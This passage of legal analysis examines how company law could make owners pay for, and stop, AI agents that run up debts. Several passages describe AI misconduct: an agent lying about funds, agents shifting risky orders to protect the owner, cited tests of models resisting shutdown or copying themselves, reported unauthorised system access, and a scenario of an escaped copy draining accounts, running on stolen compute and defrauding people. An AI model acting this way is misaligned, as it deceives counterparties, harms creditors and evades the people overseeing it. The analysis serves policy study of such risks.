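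Mixing company and personal assets is still good evidence for piercing the veil if the owner benefited. Suppose an AI agent with access to the owner's and the company's accounts pays the owner's mortgage from the company's account because it has the larger balance. The owner may never have asked for this, but shouldn't keep the benefit while the company's creditors go unpaid. If the agent instead moves money between two of the owner's companies to avoid overdraft fees, a court should probably make the companies liable for each other's debts without reaching the owner's personal assets.

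Fraud is harder because it usually requires somebody to know that a statement is false. An AI agent might falsely tell a seller that the company has $1 million in the bank. The company should answer for that statement because it put the agent in a position to make it, but the owner may have known nothing about it. Courts could reasonably hold the owner responsible if the owner left the agent running after the first such lie came to light. Even that might not be enough in Texas, where the owner must have used the company for fraud, and mainly for personal gain.

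Domination points the wrong way. An owner who reads every order and overrules the AI agent looks more like someone treating the company as a personal tool. One who switches it on and goes on holiday looks like a passive investor. If courts applied this factor mechanically, they would reward owners for not watching. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* offers some comfort here, because domination was among the weaker grounds. Courts in the 2006–2014 sample pierced in 63% of the cases where they found it, compared with 89% where the owner's and company's affairs were intertwined. (Those percentages exaggerate the force of every factor, since a judge who has decided to pierce will naturally list the facts that support doing so.)

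The remaining factor, capital, seems to me the most useful for AI agents. Keating quoted a textbook test of whether a company's capital is "trifling compared with the business to be done and the risks of loss". For a small electronics business with a human buyer placing five orders a day, $100,000 would be ample. But the owner of the reseller company allowed 40 copies of the software to make any number of deals of up to $5,000 each. At their pace of 600 deals an hour, they could have run up $3 million of debt in an hour, 30 times the company's capital. A court should measure capital against what the software could commit before anybody was likely to stop it, rather than against the sales the owner had in mind.

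On that view, the reseller company was badly undercapitalised, and the owner could have fixed this at no cost by setting a total limit. I think the sellers would probably still lose, because the majority opinion in the taxi case held that thin capital alone doesn't make an owner liable. They also chose to give credit, unlike Walkovszky, who was hit by a cab.

### Organisations with no veil to pierce

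People who run a business together without registering a company do not have limited liability. US courts have applied this rule to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs).

Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, its founders had transferred the platform from a company to the DAO to put it beyond regulators' reach. The commission sued the DAO in 2022 and delivered the papers through its website's help-chat box and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this method of delivery and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which can be sued under California law. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered the DAO to pay about $644,000, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The judgment was against the DAO, so it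 didn't settle whether token holders who had voted would have to pay.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) went further. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards for helping to run the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's own tokens and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held the tokens. A federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Samuels had plausibly described a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for the partnership's debts. He kept three of the firms in the case because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the fourth because the complaint didn't show that it had done much more than invest. He ruled only on the allegations, before any trial.

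When Lido argued that it was only software, Chhabria answered that people were allegedly running it. Investors who left every decision to an AI agent could make Lido's argument more convincingly, but they might still be partners if they owned the business together and shared its profits. If two friends ran the reseller business this way without forming a company, each could owe the full $900,000.

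They can avoid that risk by registering an LLC, which costs about $100 in Wyoming. The cases are therefore a serious threat mainly to people who don't know the rule or who refuse on principle to register.

### Splitting the reseller company

Suppose the owner instead forms 40 LLCs, puts $2,500 into each and assigns one copy of the AI agent to each company. If every copy makes 15 purchases, each company owes $22,500 and has $2,500. The sellers get 11 cents on the dollar, the same as they would from one company.

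If all 600 orders go through one of the 40 companies, that company owes $900,000 and has $2,500. The sellers get about $4 for each $1,500 order. The other 39 companies keep $97,500 between them, and the owner still owns all of it. This could happen without anyone planning it, because an AI agent that had learned to protect its owner's money might route risky orders through whichever company had the fewest assets.

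Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this kind of splitting, but present formation fees are much too low to do so. Wyoming charges $100 to form an LLC and at least $60 for each annual report, so 39 extra companies would cost $6,240 for the first year. Spending that to protect $97,500 makes sense if the owner thinks the chance of a disaster that year is above about 6%. Delaware charges $110 plus an annual tax of $300, which raises that threshold to about 16%.

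However, the owner needs only two companies, not 40. One can do the buying with $2,500 while the other holds the remaining $97,500. In Wyoming the second company costs $160, which is worth paying if the chance of disaster exceeds about one in 600. To discourage an owner who puts the chance at 1%, the fee would have to be at least $975, and honest small businesses would have to pay it too.

Splitting has a practical drawback. A buying company with $2,500 can't pay cash for a $3,000 batch of televisions, so the second company would have to keep sending it money. Those transfers are evidence that the two are one business. If money moves the other way once the buying company is insolvent, creditors can usually recover it under state laws on voidable transfers. Those laws don't always require proof of intent, which helps when software moved the money. But creditors can't use them to recover money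 that the owner never put into the buying company.

### Treating related companies as one

The taxi case left open the option of making the companies in one business liable for each other's debts, a remedy aimed directly at splitting. The sellers would then again recover 11 cents on the dollar, however many companies the owner had formed.

Courts don't freely treat separate companies as one business. South Carolina's test, as *Pertuis v. Front Roe Restaurants, Inc.* explains it, requires evidence of fraud or fundamental unfairness as well as intertwined operations. An owner who keeps 40 companies separate might avoid liability under that test. AI agents that share goals are a good reason for a stricter rule, because one company could take the blame while another kept the money, like the twins Arbel and colleagues imagine.

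A legislature could make companies automatically liable for each other's trading debts if they have the same controlling owner and use copies of the same AI agent in the same line of business. This rule wouldn't cover the two-company version, in which the second company only holds the money, unless it also applied to any company that regularly funds the first. It shouldn't cover everything a person owns, because a bakery's flour supplier has no reason to bear the losses of a ticket venture that belongs to the same person. Creditors would also need to be able to find out who owns each company, so the rule would require the kind of public ownership record that A-corps would have.

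### Required capital, bonds and insurance

Legislators could require a company to hold a minimum amount of capital before an AI agent trades for it. With a minimum of $25,000, the owner could divide $100,000 among at most four companies, and in the worst case the sellers would get about 3 cents on the dollar. A minimum of $100,000 would prevent the owner from splitting the money at all, but it would also exclude many small businesses.

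Capital requirements are also easy to satisfy on the first day and then forget. The reseller company had $100,000 and still failed nine times over. The requirement has to limit debt in proportion to capital, so that a company with $20,000 can't owe $200,000. *Confronting the Duty to Capitalize in Veil Piercing* (2025) suggests that courts develop a more flexible version from negligence law, a legal duty to give a business enough assets to pay accident victims. The owner of an AI agent could meet such a duty either by adding money or by limiting what the agent can do, which would make it attractive for AI agents.

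In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) opposes giving AI its own limited liability because engineers could program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it. He would instead require financial security, such as insurance or a surety bond, for the harm it might cause. A $100,000 bond would double what the sellers recover from one company, to 22 cents on the dollar. It would also make splitting into many companies expensive. If a bond cost 2% a year, one company would pay $2,000 annually, while 40 companies would pay a total of $80,000, most of the owner's capital.

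Werbach thinks that registering AI agents would give insurers the information they need, and that an insurance market could then grow without a government mandate. Careful businesses may well buy cover, but the owner of a company with $2,500 has little reason to, because the insurance would mainly protect other people's money. Cover therefore has to be compulsory for those who can harm strangers, as it is for drivers. The minimum also has to rise over time, or it will become inadequate, as the $10,000 minimum on Carlton's cabs did.

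Copies of the same model also pose a problem for insurers because they can fail together. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but a bad update to one model could cause failures at 500 businesses on the same afternoon. If each business had a $100,000 bond, the claims would total $50 million. An insurer could cap how many businesses using the same model it covers, and would have good reason to insist on a total spending limit before covering any of them.

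### Making owners or developers pay without fault

Strict liability would make it irrelevant whether the owner had abused the company. An owner would pay for harm the AI agent caused even after taking every sensible precaution. If it applied to all owners without limit, strict liability would deter passive investors, who have no influence over the software.

American banking law once used a compromise called "double liability". Shareholders in national banks could lose their investment and then have to pay up to the same amount again, measured by the face value of their shares. In *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), which Keating cites, the Supreme Court held shareholders liable even though they had transferred their shares in good faith to a holding company that couldn't pay. Under double liability, the owner of the reseller company would owe another $100,000, and the sellers would get 22 cents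 on the dollar. Splitting would defeat the rule, however, because the owner of a company with $2,500 would owe only another $2,500.

The table is for an owner who has $100,000 in the business and $30,000 in savings, and who can pay any extra amount the rule requires. The last column shows the worst case, in which the owner has split the business into as many companies as the rule allows, up to 40, and one of them owes the full amount.

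| Rule | Sellers' recovery per dollar, one company | Worst case after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | 11 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Court pierces the veil | 14 cents | 14 cents |
| Related companies treated as one | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| Minimum capital of $25,000 per company | 11 cents | 3 cents |
| $100,000 bond per company | 22 cents | 11 cents |
| Double liability, with savings topped up by a loan | 22 cents | 0.6 cents |

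The sellers would not come close to being paid in full under any of these rules, because the copies spent far more than the owner had. They would have been paid in full if the copies had shared a spending cap of $100,000.

Developers usually have more money than the owner of a small company. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove. These rules respond directly to the opacity of AI systems, since a claimant doesn't have to explain what went on inside the model.

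The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for professional purposes. Only human beings can claim. A homeowner could claim if defective software drove a van into the living room, even if the company operating the van had no assets. The ticket sellers couldn't, because they lost only money. It also wouldn't be obvious that the AI agent was defective, since the owner had set no total limit.

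Making developers pay for every bad purchase an agent makes would be a mistake. The developer can test the model but can't see how much money each customer has or what limits each has set, and it would have to charge careful customers for the losses of reckless ones. Strict liability fits developers better where the model causes physical harm. For trading debts, the owner is better placed to prevent the loss, and a bond or a debt limit is more likely to get creditors paid than a lawsuit against someone who has already lost the money.

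## Stopping an AI agent: charter revocation, dissolution and withdrawal

A bond or a lawsuit may recover some of the ticket sellers' money, but neither stops the AI agent that placed the orders. Company law's last resort is to end the company. This usually ends a business run by people, because the staff lose their employer and the bank closes the account. But an AI agent doesn't need an employer, and the same software can be working for another company the next day.

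### Who can end a company, and what happens to its debts

In Delaware, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke a corporation's charter. Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* lists the grounds as "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of the corporation's powers, and nonuse counts only after two years. The legislature added a similar power over LLCs only in 2018, now in Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation* (2021).

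Creditors can't sue to forfeit a corporation's charter. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (Justia), a 1954 case against a segregationist group, the judge relied on an earlier ruling that only the attorney general may do so. The attorney general also asked the court to restrain the group while the case continued. Such an order is the only part of the procedure that might come quickly enough to matter with an AI agent.

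Other versions of the power are wider. Since 1891, Kentucky's constitution has required the legislature to provide for revoking the charter of any corporation that becomes "detrimental to the interest and welfare" of the state or its citizens (Kentucky Legislature's *Forfeiture of corporate charters in case of abuse or detrimental use*). That could cover a company whose AI agent does damage without breaking any law. The *Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act*, a statute drafted by the campaign group Free Speech For People, would let citizens and shareholders sue too, if they allege three different corporate felonies within ten years. That requirement suits a large company with a long record, but an AI agent's owner may use a company for a week and then form another.

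In Delaware, a dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court orders it, so that it can answer lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts, but it can't carry on its business. Any creditor can ask the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the property. If the property doesn't cover the debts, creditors of equal rank share it in proportion to their claims. Open contracts also survive as claims. For example, if the company had promised a supplier a bonus that might still fall due, it would generally have to offer the supplier security for it. Shareholders who have already received a payout may have to return it.

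An LLC's creditors have less protection. Once the LLC files its certificate of cancellation, they generally can't sue it unless a court first nullifies the cancellation. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Declines to Nullify LLC Certificate of Cancellation* (2026) describes a case that began in 2022 and went to trial before the court refused in April 2026 to nullify the cancellation. The owner of the reseller company would have to provide for its debts before cancelling it, but sellers who thought the owner had cheated could face a similar wait.

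Property can also turn up after the winding-up is over. By then, according to the National Law Review's account of a dispute over asbestos claims, a corporation can no longer sell anything or defend itself in court, so a court has to appoint a receiver for whatever remains. If an AI agent ran the company, the remaining property might be a cryptocurrency wallet whose password is stored only in the software, and the receiver would have a legal right to the money but no way to access it.

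### How often states use the power, and what it achieves

States routinely end companies for not paying their fees. Under Delaware Code's *Failure to pay tax or file a complete annual report* (2022), a corporation that neglects its franchise tax or annual report for a year loses its charter. The secretary of state sends the governor a list of these companies every June. Most can get their charters back by paying what they owe. This process removes forgotten companies, but an AI agent can pay the bill on time every year as long as there is money in the account.

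Revocation for misconduct is much rarer. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes it as a remedy only for severe and continual crimes, even though the judge in *Massey* remarked that Delaware doesn't charter lawbreakers.

Delaware first used its power over LLCs against the companies behind Backpage, a classified-advertising website that had already pleaded guilty to crimes related to promoting human trafficking. Federal agents seized the site in April 2018, but Delaware Public Media's *AG Denn seeks to dissolve Backpage.com LLC* (2018) reported that the main company was still in good standing months later. Staying in good standing required only a $300 annual payment, according to the Associated Press (2018). The attorney general sued in November. Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019) reports that the court approved the cancellation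 the following June, with Backpage's agreement, 14 months after the seizure had stopped the website. The companies were to keep their legal existence until 31 days after the criminal charges ended, because federal prosecutors wanted to settle those cases and related claims first.

States were bolder in the 1890s, when competing companies were handing their shares to common trustees who ran the companies as one business. In 1890, New York's highest court dissolved a sugar refiner for joining the sugar trust, and Nebraska's supreme court dissolved a member of a distillers' trust in a case Open Casebook cites. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the oil trust but let it keep its charter.

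None of this broke up the sugar or oil business. New Jersey had changed its law to let one company own shares in others, so the sugar refiners regrouped there in 1891 and Standard Oil's owners did so in 1899. They still had the refineries, customers and managers, and needed only a new legal form. Reorganising took their lawyers months or years, but the owner of an AI agent could do the equivalent in an afternoon.

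New York's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, shows how hard it now is to dissolve an organization. The state's attorney general sued in August 2020, alleging that senior staff had siphoned off millions of dollars for expenses such as private jets and trips to the Bahamas. In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas as part of a plan to "dump New York". A judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in May because the NRA had not filed in good faith.

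In March 2022, 19 months after the suit began, Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the claim for dissolution. New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022) explains that the attorney general needed to show a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" of a public right. But the alleged victims were mainly the NRA, its members and its donors, and the court could help them by removing or fining the people responsible. Cohen also didn't want to punish millions of members for what their leaders had done.

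That last reason is much weaker for a company with one owner and no staff. If its AI agent keeps breaking the law, there may be no innocent organisation worth saving once the software is removed. The public harm requirement would still be an obstacle, since most bad purchases hurt only the other party to the deal.

Prosecutors have long worried that prosecuting a company could unintentionally destroy it. They usually cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and collapsed in 2002. But according to *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, the loss of the right to audit public companies, which followed from its conviction, was what "amounted to death" for the firm. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, by which time little of the firm remained. Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found that no publicly traded company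 failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and argued that the government should prosecute more of them. Selection may partly explain this finding, because prosecutors could offer the most fragile companies a deal instead. Still, large companies evidently survive a conviction if they keep their customers and licences.

### What is left when the company has gone

Dissolution takes away a company's name, its bank account and its right to make and enforce new contracts, but it doesn't affect the model. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, where thousands of other customers use it. The company supplied only the instructions, stored memory and logins that made the model its buyer, and the owner can copy those into an account for a new company.

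Revoking the charter therefore does little unless the order also binds the owner. A court could bar the owner for two years from letting any AI agent buy on credit, under any company name. Such an order must name a human, which is another reason to keep ownership on public record.

Arbel and colleagues hope that A-corps would make dissolution more meaningful. They define an AI agent as surviving for as long as its A-corp does, because the A-corp holds the property, the reputation and the contracts. Under this definition, dissolving the A-corp shuts the agent down even if the model still exists somewhere, but switching off one copy doesn't if the A-corp carries on. This gives a court something definite to end, though an AI agent may not accept the definition. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that copies might also care about their own survival, and cite tests in which some models resisted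 being shut down or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Such a copy might see the dissolution of its A-corp as only a minor setback.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it found that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about how it used their photos, and made the company delete the facial-recognition models it had built from them. A year later the commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms that relied on data collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used a facial-recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Under a 2023 settlement, it had to delete models and stop using facial recognition for five years.

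In each case the company had built or paid for something made from other people's data, and it controlled the result. An AI agent's deployer usually has no model to delete, and its developer may have done nothing wrong. Destroying a general-purpose model because one customer set no spending limit would be disproportionate. A deletion order would make more sense for what the deployer does control, such as a specially trained version of the model or the agent's memory and instructions.

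Deletion is also hard to verify, because a company can delete one copy of a file and keep another. Deletion can destroy evidence too. The memory of an AI agent that has just bought 600 batches of tickets is one of the few records of how the purchases happened, so a court should have someone preserve a copy before the owner deletes anything. Rite Aid's five-year ban is probably the better precedent, because a regulator can check whether a shop is using a system more easily than whether a file still exists.

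### Cancelling keys and freezing accounts

In the A-corp design, whoever holds the master key can cancel the permissions of a single copy. Arbel and colleagues compare this to an IT department cancelling an employee's access after their laptop is stolen, while everybody else keeps working. If the state could also remove the company's key from the register, every order would fail at the next check. At one purchase every six seconds, the copies in the reseller case would complete at most one more order with sellers who checked.

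A mistaken shutdown would take effect just as quickly, and a legitimate business could lose its Christmas sales because an official misread a report. A legislature could let the registrar suspend a key for, say, three days, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Somebody must also be able to act for the company in the meantime. A receiver without a valid key couldn't return the tickets or pay the rent, so the registrar should issue the receiver a new key when it cancels the old one.

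Banks can already freeze accounts, and a freeze would preserve the reseller company's $100,000 for its creditors. It wouldn't stop the copies, because they buy on credit and don't need the account until the bills are due.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can stop a model that runs on one company's servers. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, the AI developer Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available.

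The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed letter", in which it tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to access to them.

New York tried for 19 months to dissolve the NRA and failed, while the Commerce Department acted with one letter and no judge. The faster process involved less scrutiny. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a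 way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It replied that the flaws this had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for that reason. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

The government ended the controls on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), and Fable was back online by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). For those 18 days, a business whose AI agent depended on either model had to switch to a different model or do without.

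Withdrawing the model is far too blunt a way to stop a single AI agent. It would halt the 40 copies in the reseller case along with every other customer's work, and the owner could move the same instructions to a different model within minutes. The developer could instead close the owner's account, which would stop all 40 copies without affecting other customers. A law could require developers to do this promptly on a court's order and to refuse the same owner a new account. Developers would need to know who their customers are, as banks do.

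None of this works if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own or rented computers, and the developer can't take them back. Users can also modify the model. Arbel and colleagues mention a version of an open-weight OpenAI model from which hobbyists had stripped most of the safeguards. To stop an AI agent built on such a model, a government has to find the computer the agent runs on or cut off what it needs to keep running.

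### Can a copy survive without money?

Arbel and colleagues think that cutting off resources would do much to stop an AI agent. Their "resource constraint thesis" is that every AI agent needs computing power to act. Without it, they argue, a model's weights are like "DNA in a test tube". A copy that escaped from its company would have no assets and no legal way to hold any, so it would be "effectively unbanked". Sellers of computing power would rather deal with an A-corp, whose contracts a court will enforce. The AI agent that made the copy would also have to pay for it with money it could have spent on its own goals.

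Computing power is a running cost. Suppose a server that can run a capable model rents for $20 an hour, or $480 a day. If a copy emptied the reseller company's account before a receiver arrived, the $100,000 would keep it running for nearly seven months. After that it would have to bring in $480 a day, a modest target for software that can do paid work online or defraud people. It might not have to pay at all if it could break into somebody else's computers. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Those incidents make it harder to assume that a model couldn't run on stolen computing power for months, though they don't show that it could.

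The point about enforceable contracts is weaker than it looks. A seller needs a court when a customer pays late, but if a copy pays for its server in advance, the seller has little reason to care whether the copy could be sued.

Some hosts would accept an escaped copy for other reasons. A platform may profit by not checking who its customers are, and a human accomplice could rent the server in their own name and take a share of the earnings. Without the compulsory credential checks that Arbel and colleagues propose, a lack of legal status would mostly just inconvenience an escaped copy.

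Companies run by AI could avoid strict rules by registering abroad, as American companies once did by registering in New Jersey. The law professor Lynn LoPucki expected companies run by algorithms to move to whichever place regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues suggest restricting access to the US market and computing power, and having countries recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. These measures should work for an AI agent that needs to sell to Americans. They would do less about one that only needs to rent a server, in a country that doesn't check who is renting, to defraud people by email.

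The thesis is more convincing as a claim about limits on scale. A copy with no legal standing can't easily own a warehouse, borrow from a bank or sue a host that takes its money and switches it off. It would probably stay much poorer than an A-corp run by the same model. But a poor copy can still commit fraud, so requiring large sellers of computing power to identify their customers seems worthwhile even if some copies evade the check.

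### What dissolution would do in the reseller case

An attorney general would have little reason to act against the reseller company. It broke no criminal law, and those who lost money are private sellers who chose to give it credit. The sellers could instead join together to force it into bankruptcy, where a trustee would do much the same job as a receiver. If the bankruptcy cost $20,000, the sellers would share $80,000, or about 9 cents on the dollar instead of 11.

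Ending the company would stop anyone from running up new debts in its name. But it would not cancel the $900,000 the company already owes or make the owner pay the shortfall, and it would come long after the hour in which the copies did the damage.

| Measure | What it would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the company | New debts in the company's name | The same AI agent under a new company |
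| Order to delete the AI agent's instructions and memory | Lawful reuse by the owner | The developer's model, and any hidden copy of the files |
| Freezing the bank account | Payments | Purchases on credit |
| Cancelling the company's key | Orders to sellers who check the register | Orders to sellers who don't |
| Developer closes the owner's account | All 40 copies | The same instructions on another model |
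| Government withdraws the model | All 40 copies and every other customer's | The same instructions on another model |

To stop the purchases, a judge would do best to disable the developer's account first, because that halts every copy at once, and to freeze the bank account at the same time. The trustee should then take over the logins and keep the logs and memory for as long as the sellers can sue. Dissolution can wait until the money has been paid out.

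The owner can form a new LLC with the same instructions unless the court forbids it. The new LLC would have the same $5,000 limit on each deal and still no limit on the total, so its copies could buy another $900,000 of tickets in their first hour.
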